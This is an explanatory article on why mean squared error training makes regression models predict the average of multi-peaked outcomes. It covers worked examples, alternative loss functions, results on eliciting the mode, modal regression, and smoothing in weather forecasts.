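# Why Training with Mean Squared Error Predicts the Average of Several Possible Outcomes, and What Has Been Tried Instead

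## What does it mean for a target to have several peaks?

Regression is the task of predicting a number from an input, such as tomorrow's temperature from today's weather map or a steering angle from a camera image. In machine learning, the predictor is a model, usually a neural network, with many adjustable parameters. Training adjusts these parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the outcomes in a collection of recorded examples. The usual loss in regression is mean squared error (MSE), which squares the difference between each prediction and its outcome and averages the squares over all the examples.

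MSE is easy to compute and works well for many problems. But a model that minimises it predicts the average of the possible outcomes for each input, and sometimes that average is an outcome that never happens.

Let x be the input and y the outcome, or target. Even when x is fixed, y can usually take a range of values, some more probable than others. The conditional distribution, p(y|x), describes how probable the possible values of y are for that x. When y is continuous, p(y|x) is a curve over the number line, high where outcomes are concentrated and close to zero where they almost never fall, with a total area of 1 under it. A point prediction is a single value of y, without any information about the other possible outcomes.

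The most familiar curve of this kind is the bell curve, or Gaussian. Its centre and its standard deviation, which measures its width, fully determine it. About 95% of outcomes fall within two standard deviations of the centre.

A distribution's "typical" value can be its mean, median or mode. The mean is the average, the median has half the outcomes on each side of it, and the mode is the most common value, where the curve is highest. For a Gaussian all three are equal, so it hardly matters which one a model predicts, but for other distributions they can differ. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, gives the example of 10,000 random numbers from an exponential distribution, which has a long tail to the right. Their mean is 1.001, their median 0.684 and their mode 0.254. A distribution can also have more than one mode. OpenStax's textbook chapter *Measures of the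 Center of the Data* gives the example of five exam scores, 430, 430, 480, 480 and 495. The modes are 430 and 480, and the mean is 463, which is not one of the scores.

In the textbook sense, two modes means a tie for the most common value. People who build prediction models use the word more loosely: a mode, or peak, is any region of high probability, and the peaks of one distribution need not be equally high. A distribution with two or more separate peaks is multi-peaked. (The technical literature mostly says "multimodal", a word that also describes models that handle both text and images.)

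### A car and an obstacle

Henning's *Why an MSE Loss Might Make Your Self-Driving Car Crash* describes a highway lane that splits in two. Some drivers steer left and others right, so the possible steering angles for a single camera image form two peaks, and their mean points the car between the lanes.

A tidier version of the scene, with numbers, makes the effect easy to calculate. A car is approaching an obstacle in the middle of the road. The input x is what the camera shows, and y is the car's sideways position as it draws level with the obstacle, with 0 for dead centre. Half the drivers in the data pass on the left, near y = -1, and half on the right, near y = +1. Around each of these positions the outcomes form a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.1. In symbols,

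p(y|x) = ½ N(y; -1, 0.1²) + ½ N(y; +1, 0.1²),

where N(y; c, s²) is the bell curve with centre c and standard deviation s.

The mean of this distribution is 0, where the obstacle is. The median is also 0 by symmetry, although any value well inside the gap splits the data almost exactly in half. Only the modes, at -1 and +1, are positions where drivers usually pass. A driver would have to stray at least five standard deviations from the chosen side to pass within 0.5 of the centre, which happens about once in 3.5 million passes.

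Adding a measure of spread to the mean does not help much. The standard deviation of the whole distribution is about 1.005, nearly all of it due to the distance between the peaks. Someone who drew a bell curve from only the mean and standard deviation would conclude that 38% of cars pass within 0.5 of the centre. Bishop (1994) pointed out in *Mixture Density Networks* that ordinary MSE training provides only the conditional average and one overall variance, so it cannot distinguish a Gaussian from any other distribution that shares them. As a remedy, Bishop proposed a network that outputs a set of bell curves instead of a single number.

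Two groups of outcomes can form a single peak. Two equally weighted bell curves of the same width have a single peak when added together unless their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. In the car example, the centres are twenty standard deviations apart.

### Where the peaks come from

Often the input leaves out something that decides the outcome, which statisticians call a hidden variable. In the car example, it could be the driver's route, since drivers who turn off at the next junction on the right pass on the right. For drivers with the same route, the outcomes form one narrow bell curve. The camera image does not show the route, so p(y|x) is the sum of these curves, each weighted by how common its route is. *Resolving Multi-Modal Regression by Difference-Quotient-Based Clustering* (2026) defines the problem by the fact that only x is available at prediction time, with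 no label for the group that produced the outcome.

Physical scenes have hidden variables too. In *What Happens Next?*, Boduljak, Karazija and colleagues (2025) used a single still image to predict how objects will move. A photograph does not show how fast anything is moving or which forces act on it, so many futures are compatible with the same picture. They showed this in simulation by starting from one image and drawing the initial velocities at random.

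Inverse problems produce several peaks in a different way. In a forward problem, a cause has one effect, apart from noise. In the inverse problem, only the effect is known, and several causes may fit it. Bishop's smallest example is a set of 1,000 points from the rule x = t + 0.3 sin(2πt), plus a little noise. Predicting x from t is easy, and a small network trained with squared error fits the data very well. Training the same way to predict t from x gives a very poor fit, because an x of 0.5 could have come from a t near 0.2, 0.5 or 0.8. At x = 0.2 or x = 0.8, there is only one answer. So whether a target has several peaks depends on which variable is being predicted, and it can change from one input to the next.

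Bishop's second example is a robot arm with two links, of lengths 0.8 and 0.2. The joint angles determine where the hand ends up, but controlling the arm requires finding the angles that bring the hand to a given point. For many points there are two answers, one with the elbow up and one with the elbow down. The two elbow angles lie equally far on either side of 180 degrees, so their average is always a straight arm. For example, the arm can reach a point 0.92 from its base by bending its elbow to about 120 or about 240 degrees. At the average of 180 degrees, it stretches to its full length of 1.0 and overshoots. When Bishop trained an ordinary network on 1,000 random poses, the network put the hand at the outer edge of the arm's reach wherever both poses were possible.

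*Pointwise Metrics Mislead* (Baattrup, Jeppe and colleagues, 2026) uses an even simpler inverse problem as a test case for scientific measurement, which is to recover z from a noisy reading of z². A reading of 9 is equally compatible with +3 and -3, so the distribution of z has the same form as the car's. The trouble with averages in such problems was known before Bishop's work. *Reconstruction of sequential data with density models* (2011) credits Jordan (1990) and Jordan and Rumelhart (1992) with pointing out that the mean of several solutions may not be a possible value.

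The atmosphere is chaotic, so tiny differences in its starting state grow over time. Forecasters therefore run the same weather model many times from slightly different starting points, producing a set of runs called an ensemble. Bertossa, Hitchcock and colleagues (2021), in *Bimodality in ensemble forecasts of 2 m temperature*, looked for two-peaked temperature forecasts in five years of 50-run ensembles from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Their test required at least five runs in each peak, and at least one peak 1.18 times as high as the dip between them. It wrongly found two peaks in about 5% of artificial forecasts with a single peak. In real forecasts for the second and third weeks ahead, it found two peaks in 10.2% of cases averaged over the globe, and in more than 30% in some regions. The global figure is only about twice the false-alarm rate, so the regional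 results are stronger evidence. Over some land areas the peaks were around 15 °C apart, and the ensemble's mean fell near the low point between them.

Bertossa and colleagues suggest two possible reasons why temperatures split like this. At one place in the Southern Ocean, the warmer peak was close to the freezing point of water, perhaps because the sea was open in those runs, while in the colder runs ice cut the air off from the warmer water below. Elsewhere, some runs may develop a cyclone that brings in warm air and others may not. These are hypotheses, since they examined one variable at one location at a time. Chaos also fits the earlier description of a hidden variable, because the exact starting state determines which way the weather goes and nobody can measure it exactly.

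A target can have several peaks because people in the same situation make different choices. Liang, Jiang and colleagues (2019), in *The Garden of Forking Paths*, rebuilt seven real street scenes in a driving simulator and asked human annotators to steer a pedestrian onwards from the same recorded past. This produced an average of 5.9 futures for each of 127 pedestrians. The researchers picked the destinations, about three per pedestrian, so the data set shows which paths are plausible but not how often real pedestrians take each one. Measuring those frequencies would require watching many people in the same spot with the same history, which hardly ever happens outside a simulator.

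### What more data can remove, and what it cannot

If a car maker has recorded only five passes of the obstacle, there is a one in sixteen chance that all five went the same way and the data show only one peak. After a million passes, both peaks are obvious and the split between left and right is known to within about a tenth of a percentage point, but the next driver is still as likely to go left as right. Statisticians call uncertainty that shrinks with more examples epistemic, and uncertainty that remains with unlimited examples aleatoric. The two peaks reflect aleatoric uncertainty, and Baattrup and colleagues stress that the bias they cause in a point prediction does not shrink as the data set grows.

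A better input can remove the extra peaks, though. *JUCAL* (2026) gives the practical rule that collecting more examples reduces epistemic uncertainty, while measuring more features of each example reduces aleatoric uncertainty. If the car's input included the planned route, the target would have only one peak for each route. Extra features reduce aleatoric uncertainty only on average, because an extra fact can make a particular outcome harder to predict. They also tend to raise epistemic uncertainty, especially when they carry little information, since the model has more to learn from the same number of examples.

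That rule suggests why the boundary is disputed, since one more feature can remove supposedly "irreducible" uncertainty. ICLR Blogposts' *Reexamining the Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Dichotomy* collects contradictory definitions from the literature and gives the example of a chatbot that can ask the user a follow-up question. It is unclear whether the chatbot's uncertainty before asking counts as reducible. One answer the post discusses, from the engineers Der Kiureghian and Ditlevsen, is that the label only records which uncertainties a modeller intends to reduce. The dispute matters less for regression than it might, because p(y|x) is always relative to a particular x. Once the model's inputs are fixed, collecting more examples does not remove the peaks in p(y|x).

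Young (2026), in *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind*, constructs a case that fits neither category. All the training data come from one situation, where the outcome is a fair coin flip. In a second situation, a hidden bit determines the outcome. No amount of data from the first situation gives any clue to that bit, but a single observation from the second reveals it. Similarly, a forecaster trained only on one-way streets might have to predict which side of the road people use in an unfamiliar country. A sensible forecast has two peaks, left and right, although everyone in that country drives on the same side. These peaks reflect what the forecaster does not know, whereas the peaks in the obstacle example reflect what drivers do, and both would remain after another observation.

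### One outcome per input

Each training example for regression pairs one x with one y. Henning treats each driver as drawing one sample from p(y|x). The driver sees an image and picks a steering angle, and the pair goes into the data set. One pass might be recorded as +0.96 and another as -1.08. No record contains both options for the same moment, because each driver passed the obstacle once. Boduljak and colleagues face the same restriction with moving objects, where real data contain only one future for each starting image.

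The model therefore has to infer the second peak from other examples with similar inputs. Four nearly identical images might come with outcomes of -1.08, +0.96, +1.03 and -0.94. Together they suggest two peaks, but taken one at a time they are equally consistent with a rule that gives each image exactly one correct answer and switches between left and right because of a small detail, such as a shadow on the road. The four pairs alone are not enough to tell which explanation is right. A model that favours smooth functions will pool them, while one flexible enough to memorise its examples may not. Pooling also has risks, since, as Boduljak and colleagues note, blending the motions of two rigid objects does not, in general, give the motion of a rigid object.

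The same problem affects testing. Liang and colleagues show a pedestrian who could plausibly walk to any of several parked cars. The recording contains only the path the person took, so a forecast that sends the pedestrian to another car counts as an error, however reasonable it was. For this reason, Liang and colleagues had annotators act out the alternatives.

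## Why does squared error lead a model to predict the average?

Each recorded input comes with a single outcome, so a model has to combine the outcomes of similar inputs into one prediction, and the loss determines how. Expected squared error is lowest when the model predicts the conditional mean, E[y|x], which is the average of the outcomes that can follow from x, weighted by their probability.

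To see why, fix one input x. Let m be the conditional mean and a the model's prediction. The error on an outcome y has two parts:

y - a = (y - m) + (m - a)

Squaring both sides gives

(y - a)² = (y - m)² + 2(y - m)(m - a) + (m - a)²

Now average over all the outcomes that can follow from x. The first term becomes the conditional variance, Var(y|x), which measures how widely the outcomes scatter around their own mean. In the middle term, (m - a) is the same for every outcome and (y - m) averages to zero, because m is the average of y. So the middle term drops out. The last term does not contain y, so averaging leaves it unchanged. The result is

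E[(y - a)² | x] = Var(y|x) + (m - a)²

The prediction a appears only in the last term, which is zero when a = m and positive otherwise, so the conditional mean is the only minimiser. The proof assumes only that the distribution has finite variance.

The training loss also averages over inputs. A model that can give any answer to any input minimizes the total loss by predicting the conditional mean for each input. *DADF* (2026), a paper on predicting how long people watch videos, uses the same algebra to split a model's total loss in two. One part is the average conditional variance, which no model with those inputs can remove. The other is the average squared distance between the model's predictions and the conditional means.

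In the car example, the conditional variance is 1.01 (a standard deviation of about 1.005). Predicting 0, where the obstacle is, gives an expected squared error of 1.01, while predicting +1 gives 1.01 + 1² = 2.01. A prediction of +1 is almost exactly right half the time, but the other half it is off by about 2, which squares to 4. A prediction of 0 is off by about 1 every time. Squaring makes one miss of 2 count as much as four misses of 1, so predicting 0 has the lower average squared error even though it is never almost exactly right.

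Ranking the two predictions by probability density reverses their order. The density p(y|x) is about 2 at each peak and about 8 × 10⁻²² at 0, lower by a factor of roughly e⁵⁰.

Now suppose 70% of drivers pass on the right, at +1, and 30% on the left. The mean moves to 0.4 and the variance falls to 0.85, which is the expected squared error of predicting 0.4. Predicting +1, where most drivers go, has a higher expected squared error of 1.21, even though the density there is about 66 million times higher than at 0.4.

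### How each example moves the prediction

During training, an optimiser goes through the examples in small batches and adjusts the parameters a little each time to reduce the loss, rather than solving the equation above. The slope of the squared error with respect to the prediction is 2(a - y), so each example pulls the prediction towards its own outcome with a strength proportional to the distance between them.

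The four passes from earlier were at -1.08, +0.96, +1.03 and -0.94. If the model predicts 0 for all four images, the two leftward pulls add up to 2.02 and the two rightward pulls to 1.99. These almost cancel, and they cancel exactly when the model predicts the average of the four values, -0.0075.

If the prediction starts at +1, examples of drivers who passed on the right hardly change it, because it already matches them. Examples of drivers who passed on the left change it a lot. If each example moves the prediction a fifth of the way towards its outcome, the prediction is on average at 0.8 after one example and about 0.11 after ten. Once it reaches 0, each further example still moves it up or down by about 0.2, but these moves cancel in the long run, and optimisers usually shrink the step size to make them smaller.

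### Squared error as fitting one bell curve

Squared error can also be interpreted in terms of probability. Suppose the model's output a is the centre of a bell curve with a fixed standard deviation s. The logarithm of the density that this curve gives to an outcome y is -(y - a)²/(2s²) plus a constant. Maximum likelihood, the standard method for fitting a distribution, picks the a that makes the recorded outcomes as probable as possible, which here is the a with the smallest squared error.

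Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2026) use this equivalence in *MMPD* to explain why time series forecasts trained with squared error are so limited. The implied distribution has one peak, is symmetric, has the same width everywhere and treats each future time step as independent of the others. They note that absolute error corresponds in the same way to a Laplace distribution, which has a sharp peak and heavier tails.

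The conditional mean minimises squared error for any distribution with finite variance, so m is the correct average even if the outcomes have two peaks. The common shorthand "MSE assumes a Gaussian" can therefore mislead. The Gaussian assumption causes errors when someone treats it as the actual distribution of outcomes, as with the bell curve that wrongly put 38% of cars close to the obstacle.

### The "mean collapse" proposition

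Two 2026 papers from largely the same team state the problem as a formal proposition. Both discuss short-video apps, which predict how many seconds a user will watch a clip. *FlowTime* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes an "aggressive" user who either skips a video at once or watches it to the end. If half of this user's viewings last 2 seconds and half last 60, a model trained with squared error predicts the average, 31 seconds.

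Their "mean collapse effect" concerns peaks of width σ (the standard deviation) whose centres are at least Δ apart. As Δ/σ grows without limit, the density at the prediction with the lowest squared error goes to zero. The proof first shows that this prediction is the conditional mean and then works out the case of two equal peaks. The mean lies halfway between them, at a distance of Δ/2 from each, and the density there is

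exp(-Δ²/8σ²) / (σ√(2π))

For the car, Δ = 2 and σ = 0.1, so the exponent is -50, which agrees with the factor of e⁵⁰ above. The density at the midpoint falls quickly as the peaks move apart. It is 27% of the density at a peak when the peaks are four standard deviations apart, and about 2% when they are six apart.

The proof is correct for two equal peaks, apart from a technicality. Density depends on the units of y, so if σ shrinks fast enough, the density at the midpoint can grow even while Δ/σ goes to infinity. The ratio of the midpoint's density to the peak's avoids this problem and does go to zero. For two unequal peaks, the result still holds at any fixed split, since the mean lies a fixed fraction of the way between them. But the peaks have to be farther apart when one dominates. If 95% of drivers pass on the right, the mean is 0.9, only one standard deviation from the main peak, and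 the density there is still 61% of the peak's.

*DiffoR* (Ma, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the same proof and adds that it extends to more peaks because the mean lies between them, but this is not true in general. With three equal peaks at -1, 0 and +1, the mean is 0, which is the top of the middle peak. Spacing the peaks further apart evenly does not change this. Squared error still leads the model to predict the average, but here the average happens to be a likely outcome.

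### Other losses for a single prediction

An obvious response is to use a different loss. Statisticians call a loss consistent for a property of a distribution, such as its mean or median, if predicting that property minimizes the expected loss. Gneiting's *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (2009) collects the main results.

Many losses besides squared error lead to the mean. A theorem by Savage from 1971 shows that, under mild conditions, a loss is consistent for the mean exactly when it has the form

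φ(y) - φ(a) - φ'(a)(y - a)

where φ is a convex function, meaning one that curves upwards. These are the Bregman losses. Each measures how far the curve φ, at the outcome y, lies above the straight line that touches the curve at the prediction a. Choosing φ(y) = y² gives (y - a)², and squared error is the only symmetric member of the family, up to a constant factor. The slope of a Bregman loss, which Arya and Ong (2026), in *Elicitation and Decision Geometry in Single-Index Bandits*, use in their analysis of sequential decisions, is φ''(a)(a - y). Each example's pull is still proportional to its distance, and φ''(a) multiplies all the pulls at a given prediction by the same factor, so they balance at the same point.

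The usual losses for predicting the probability of a yes-or-no event are Bregman losses too. If y is 1 when a driver passes on the right and 0 otherwise, the average of y is the probability of passing on the right. A model that outputs 0.5 is also averaging, but here the average completely describes the possible outcomes.

Weighting the errors can move the best prediction close to a peak, but for reasons that have little to do with how likely the peaks are. In the video example, dividing the squared error by the square of the outcome, which gives the squared percentage error, moves the best prediction from 31 seconds to about 2.1. Dividing by the square of the prediction instead moves it to about 58. If 90% of viewers finished the video, the best prediction under squared percentage error would still be only 2.6 seconds.

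Absolute error, |y - a|, is minimized by the median instead of the mean. Each example's gradient has the same size however far the example is from the prediction, so the gradients cancel when as many outcomes lie below the prediction as above it. With a 70/30 split, the median is 0.94, inside the larger peak. Predicting it gives a mean absolute error of 0.65, compared with 0.84 for the conditional mean.

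With an even split, the median settles almost nothing. Any prediction between about -0.7 and +0.7 has a mean absolute error of 1.00, so a trained model could end up anywhere in the gap. The result is also unstable. If the share passing on the right rises from 49% to 51%, the median jumps from -0.79 to +0.79, while the mean moves by only 0.04. (Giving the left and right pulls different strengths produces other quantiles instead of the median.)

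Huber loss, a popular compromise, is quadratic for errors below a threshold and linear above it. An example's pull grows with distance up to the threshold and then stays constant. The best prediction is called the Huber mean, which *Point forecasting and forecast evaluation with generalized Huber loss* (2021) describes as an intermediary between the median and the mean. A larger threshold moves it towards the mean. This is what each loss gives for the car:

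| Loss | Best prediction, 50/50 split | Best prediction, 70/30 split |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error and other Bregman losses | 0 | 0.40 |
| Huber loss, threshold 1 | 0 | 0.57 |
| Huber loss, threshold 0.5 | anywhere from about -0.3 to +0.3 | 0.79 |
| Absolute error | anywhere from about -0.7 to +0.7 | 0.94 |
| Zero-one loss, tolerance 0.1 | -1 or +1 | +1 |

(Bregman losses such as those built on y log y need positive outcomes, so they would apply only after a shift of the scale.)

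The zero-one loss in the last row is 0 if the prediction is within a set tolerance of the outcome and 1 otherwise. Distant outcomes don't affect which prediction minimizes it, so it is the only loss in the table that is always minimized at a peak.

### Why no loss yields the mode

Under the zero-one loss in the last row, the best prediction is the midpoint of the interval that captures the most outcomes, which can differ from the mode depending on the tolerance. Suppose 40% of drivers keep tightly to +1, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and 60% spread out around -1, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The curve is highest at +1, so that is the mode. With a tolerance of 0.1, an interval around +1 captures 27% of drivers and one around -1 captures 10%, so the best prediction is the mode. With a tolerance of 0.5, the interval around -1 captures 41% and the one around +1 captures 40%, so the best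 prediction moves to about -1.

The midpoint approaches the mode as the tolerance shrinks to zero, but no single tolerance gives the mode for every distribution. In 2009, Gneiting did not know whether some other loss would. Heinrich proved in 2014 that none does if the distribution can have any density. Heinrich-Mertsching and Fissler explain in *Is the mode elicitable relative to unimodal distributions?* (2021) that the 2014 proof relied on densities with a very tall, very thin peak that holds almost no probability. A sample of any size might contain no outcomes from that peak.

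They doubted that such a strange case mattered much in practice, and proved a stronger result. No loss makes the mode the best prediction for every distribution, even if all the distributions are continuous and have just one peak. The proof starts from a density that is almost flat between 0 and 1, with a barely visible bump at 0.3. If such a loss existed, predicting 0.3 would have a lower expected loss than predicting 0.7, and moving the bump to 0.7 would reverse the order. As the bump shrinks, both densities approach the same flat one, so the two predictions must have equal average losses over the interval. The same reasoning applies to every interval that contains both predictions. Some further steps show that the loss must be the same for both predictions at practically every outcome, so their expected losses cannot differ as required.

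The mode is hard to target with a loss function because an expected loss adds up contributions over ranges of outcomes, while the mode depends on the height of the probability density at a single point. This problem disappears when outcomes fall into separate categories, because each category has its own probability. Predicting the mode then minimizes the expected zero-one loss, which only checks whether the prediction equals the outcome.

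Some quantities that no loss yields directly can be calculated from others that a model can learn, as the variance can from the mean of y and the mean of y². Dearborn and Frongillo (2018), in *On the Indirect Elicitability of the Mode and Modal Interval*, showed that this method fails for the mode. No fixed number of well-behaved quantities of this kind is enough to calculate it, even if every distribution is a sum of bell curves of the same width. For any such list of quantities, they constructed a distribution with more peaks than the list has entries, all of nearly equal height. Which peak is tallest can then change without altering anything on the list. The construction requires that the number of peaks be unlimited, so it doesn't rule out methods that assume only a few.

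Dearborn and Frongillo also describe a simulation in which Heinrich estimated the mode from a limited amount of data. The true distribution had two peaks of different heights, and Heinrich used the zero-one loss at six tolerances between 0.001 and 0.5. At each tolerance, the estimate was closer to the true mode than to the lower peak in at most 438 of 1,000 trials, which is worse than guessing. Tolerances below 0.1 did even worse because very narrow intervals contain too few points to count reliably.

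### What modal regression does instead

Modal regression methods predict the mode despite the impossibility result, either by adding assumptions or by estimating part of the distribution. According to *Convolution Mode Regression* (2024), Lee proposed in 1989 to replace the zero-one loss with a smoothed version. Smoothing helps because the zero-one loss is flat almost everywhere, so an optimiser has no slope to follow. The width of the smoothing then plays the role of the tolerance.

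Other methods estimate the density itself and look for its peaks. *Nonparametric modal regression with missing response observations* (2025) credits one of these, the conditional mean-shift algorithm, to Einbeck and Tutz (2006). The algorithm starts from a candidate value of y and replaces it with a weighted average of the recorded outcomes, giving the most weight to examples with a similar input and an outcome close to the candidate. Repeating this moves the candidate uphill to the nearest peak, and starting from several candidates finds several peaks. Because distant outcomes get little weight, the drivers at -1 have little effect on a candidate near +1. The user has to choose how quickly the weights fall off with distance, and comparisons between inputs become unreliable when each input consists of many numbers.

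A third approach assumes a family of distributions and rewrites its formula so that the mode is one of the parameters to fit. *Parametric modal regression for right-censored positive responses* (2026) applies this to data in which some outcomes are known only to exceed a certain value, such as the survival times of patients who are still alive when a study ends. *Regularized parametric modal regression for positive responses with high-dimensional covariates* (2026) extends the approach to many input variables, using the Gamma, Weibull and lognormal distributions. These distributions have long tails, so they help when a few very large outcomes pull the mean away from the typical one, but they never have more than one peak, so they cannot represent a car that may pass on either side.

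*An implicit function learning approach for parametric modal regression* (Pan, Imani and colleagues, 2020) describes a neural network that can predict several peaks in the distribution of outcomes. One of the test problems, a noisy circle, has the same distribution at x = 0 as the car example. The network takes x and a candidate y and outputs a number f(x, y), which should be the signed distance from y to the nearest peak. Training pushes f towards zero at the recorded outcomes and pushes its slope in y towards -1, which stops the network from outputting zero everywhere. To make a prediction, they try 200 evenly spaced values of y and keep those where the training loss has a local minimum.

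In a version of the circle with an 80/20 split, this sometimes produced false peaks. Adding a penalty on the curvature of f made both true peaks clear at an input where the plain version had done poorly, and the loss was lower at the more likely peak. The method avoids the impossibility result by assuming that outcomes scatter around each peak in a bell curve of the same width. It also has to run a search for every prediction.

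### When the model does not reach the average

The derivation assumes a model that can represent any function and is trained on unlimited data. Real networks have limited capacity and limited data, so their predictions deviate from the conditional mean in different ways.

With too little data, the estimate of the mean is noisy. The outcomes in the car example have a standard deviation of about 1, so the average of 25 similar passes is typically off by 0.2. A network that memorises its examples instead of pooling them can reach zero training loss. Its prediction for a new image is then roughly a copy of one driver's choice. Such predictions fall inside the peaks, but their expected squared error on new drivers is 2.02, twice that of the mean. Developers who stop training when the error on held-out examples is lowest will therefore tend to choose a version that averages.

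A network with too little capacity averages outcomes even when the input distinguishes them. Suppose a small indicator light in the camera image shows which way the driver will turn, so the distribution of outcomes given the full image has a single peak. A network too coarse to detect the light will treat images of left and right turns as the same input and predict a position between the lanes. Of the functions the network can represent, the one with the lowest expected squared error is the one closest to the conditional mean on average. The choice of Bregman loss does matter in this case, because φ'' determines which errors count most when the model cannot remove them all.

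*DADF* offers a way to detect when a model has not reached the conditional mean. At the conditional mean, the remaining errors average to zero for every input, so the input can't be used to predict them. If a second model can predict the first model's errors, the first model has not reached the mean, and its mean squared error could still fall by exactly the average square of the predictable part. In tests on seven existing watch-time models and two public data sets, correcting for predicted errors reduced mean absolute error by 4.33% on average. In a live app, the reduction was 12.57%. Because these figures measure absolute error, they don't directly show how far the models were from the conditional mean, but they suggest that large production systems still make some predictable errors.

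## Why do averaged forecasts look smooth, and why does it get worse further ahead?

A weather map, a video frame or a month of daily sales consists of many numbers. MSE adds up the squared errors of all of them, so the best prediction for each number is its own conditional mean, whatever the model predicts for its neighbours. Together, these means form a map or picture with less detail than any possible outcome.

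### Edges, waves and paths

Suppose a row of pixels in a video frame is dark (0) on the left and bright (1) on the right, with a sharp edge in between. The object is moving, and in the next frame the edge is equally likely to be at any of ten neighbouring positions. The first pixel is dark in every case, the next is bright in one case out of ten, the one after that in two, and so on, so the averages climb from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1 across eleven pixels. This grey ramp has a lower expected squared error than a sharp edge in the middle (1.65 against 2.5, summed over the row), even though none of the possible frames contains a grey pixel. In *Deep Multi-Scale Video Prediction Beyond Mean Square Error* (2016), Mathieu, Couprie and LeCun attributed this kind of blur to squared error and tried other losses to sharpen the frames.

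Waves lose height. Suppose a model knows the shape of a wave but not exactly where its crests will be, and the uncertainty in the phase is a bell curve with standard deviation s. (Phase is the position along the cycle, which is 2π, or about 6.28 radians, long.) Early and late crests partly cancel, and the average is a wave of the same length whose height is a fraction

exp(-s²/2)

of the original. At s = 1 radian, about a sixth of a cycle, 61% of the height remains. At s = 2 it is 14%.

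Time series forecasts flatten in the same way. If a price is 100 today and is equally likely to rise by 1 every day or fall by 1 every day, it will be 110 or 90 after ten days. The average stays at 100, so the forecast is a flat line. If sales will jump by 10 units on one of the next five days, each equally likely, the average shows an increase of 2 on each day.

The price distribution has two peaks, but a forecast can also be smooth when the distribution has only one. In the wave example, the phase has a single broad peak. Temperature ten days ahead often does too, centred near the normal value for the season. The best forecast then stays close to that normal value every day, while the real temperature goes up and down. So a smooth forecast shows that the outcome is uncertain, but not that its distribution has more than one peak.

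### Why the best amplitude equals the correlation

Weather forecasting has the best evidence on over-smoothing, because AI weather models predict millions of numbers at once and meteorologists can check them against detailed records. Most first-generation AI weather models are deterministic, meaning they give one forecast for each starting state. In *Fixing the Double Penalty in Data-Driven Weather Forecasting*, Subich, Husain and colleagues (2025) worked out how much such a forecast should vary to minimize squared error.

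Let Y be the outcome, measured as a deviation from its normal value and scaled to a standard deviation of 1. Let X be the forecast, with standard deviation σ and correlation ρ with the outcome. The average of X² is σ², the average of Y² is 1 and the average of XY is ρσ, so the expected squared error is

E[(X - Y)²] = σ² + 1 - 2ρσ = (σ - ρ)² + 1 - ρ²

For a fixed correlation, the error is lowest at σ = ρ. A forecast with a correlation of 0.6 therefore has its lowest squared error, 0.64, when it varies 0.6 times as much as the outcome. If it varied as much as the outcome, its squared error would be 0.80.

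Always predicting the normal value gives an error of 1, while a full-amplitude forecast has an error of 2(1 - ρ), where ρ is the correlation. A forecast with a correlation between 0 and 0.5 therefore contains real information but scores worse than the normal value unless it is damped. Subich and colleagues describe X and Y as bell curves, but the algebra uses only their variances and correlation, so the result also holds for distributions with several peaks.

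The same calculation works separately for each spatial scale. Any map of the globe is a sum of wave patterns called spherical harmonics, as a sound is a sum of frequencies. Each pattern has a wavenumber k, roughly the number of waves that fit around the Earth, so its wavelength is about 40,000 km divided by k. The squared error of the whole map equals the sum of the squared errors at each wavenumber (Parseval's theorem). At each scale, the ratio of forecast amplitude to true amplitude that minimizes squared error equals the coherence, which is the correlation between forecast and truth at that scale.

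Subich and colleagues checked this on GraphCast, a weather model from Google DeepMind, by tracking temperature patterns about 400 km long while training a low-resolution version. After an early adjustment, the amplitude ratio and coherence stayed close together. The model first smoothed these patterns, then slowly restored part of their strength as it learned to predict them.

Garg, Gergel and colleagues (2026) prove in *The Recipe Matters More Than the Kitchen* that, at each scale, the energy missing from the best MSE forecast equals the variance that the starting state leaves undetermined. Energy is proportional to the square of the amplitude, so with a correlation of 0.6, the forecast keeps 36% of the energy and loses 64%, which matches the remaining squared error of 0.64.

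### A storm in the wrong place

Meteorologists call a practical version of this problem the double penalty. If a forecast puts a storm in the wrong place, squared error penalizes it twice, once for missing the real storm and once for predicting one that did not occur. Subich and colleagues trace the idea to 1995, when the double penalty mainly made it hard to compare physics-based models fairly. In a model trained with squared error, it also changes the forecasts.

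Suppose a storm covers ten grid cells with a strength of 1 and is equally likely to hit either of two separate places. A forecast that picks one place has a squared error of 0 half the time and 20 the other half, so 10 on average. A forecast with no storm also has an error of 10. The best forecast shows a storm of half strength in both places, which has an error of 5. With five possible places, the best forecast has five storms of strength 0.2, and picking one place at full strength gives an average error of 16. A model can therefore lower its error by predicting a weak storm in every possible place. *PhysMetrics.Weather* (Kasteleyn, Maier and colleagues, 2026) describes such forecasts as a smoothed average of possible future states.

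Small features suffer more from a given position error. Garg and colleagues treat a weather feature as a wave with amplitude A and show that putting it at a phase error φ costs A²(1 - cos φ). For a 50 km error, the phase error is tiny for a wave that fits around the globe five times, and about a quarter of a cycle for one that fits 200 times. The penalty is around 1,300 times larger for the shorter wave. (They give a factor of 1,600, from an approximation that holds only for small phase errors.)

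Leaving the wave out gives a mean squared error of A²/2. This is lower than the error from predicting the wave in the wrong place once cos φ is below ½, which means a displacement of more than a sixth of a wavelength. Garg and colleagues put the threshold at about half a wavelength, but this doesn't follow from their formula. For a 500 km wave, the threshold is about 80 km rather than 250 km, so omission gives the lower error even when position errors are fairly small. The one-sixth threshold also agrees with the earlier one, since a wave displaced by a sixth of its length has a correlation of 0.5 with the truth.

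### Why the smoothing grows with time

The wave formula shows how the average changes as the wave's position becomes less certain. The table gives the share of the wave's height that remains after averaging, for three values of the position's standard deviation.

| Wavelength | 50 km uncertainty | 100 km uncertainty | 200 km uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 km | 99.7% | 99% | 95% |
| 1,000 km | 95% | 82% | 45% |
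| 400 km | 73% | 29% | 0.7% |
| 200 km | 29% | 0.7% | practically 0 |

The fastest-growing errors in the atmosphere double roughly every one and a half to two days, according to the estimates that Garg and colleagues use. If the position error doubled every two days, each column would describe a forecast two days further ahead than the one before. The 200 km waves are already faint in the first column, while the 4,000 km waves have barely faded in the last. In the real atmosphere, small-scale errors also grow faster than large-scale ones, which makes this difference larger.

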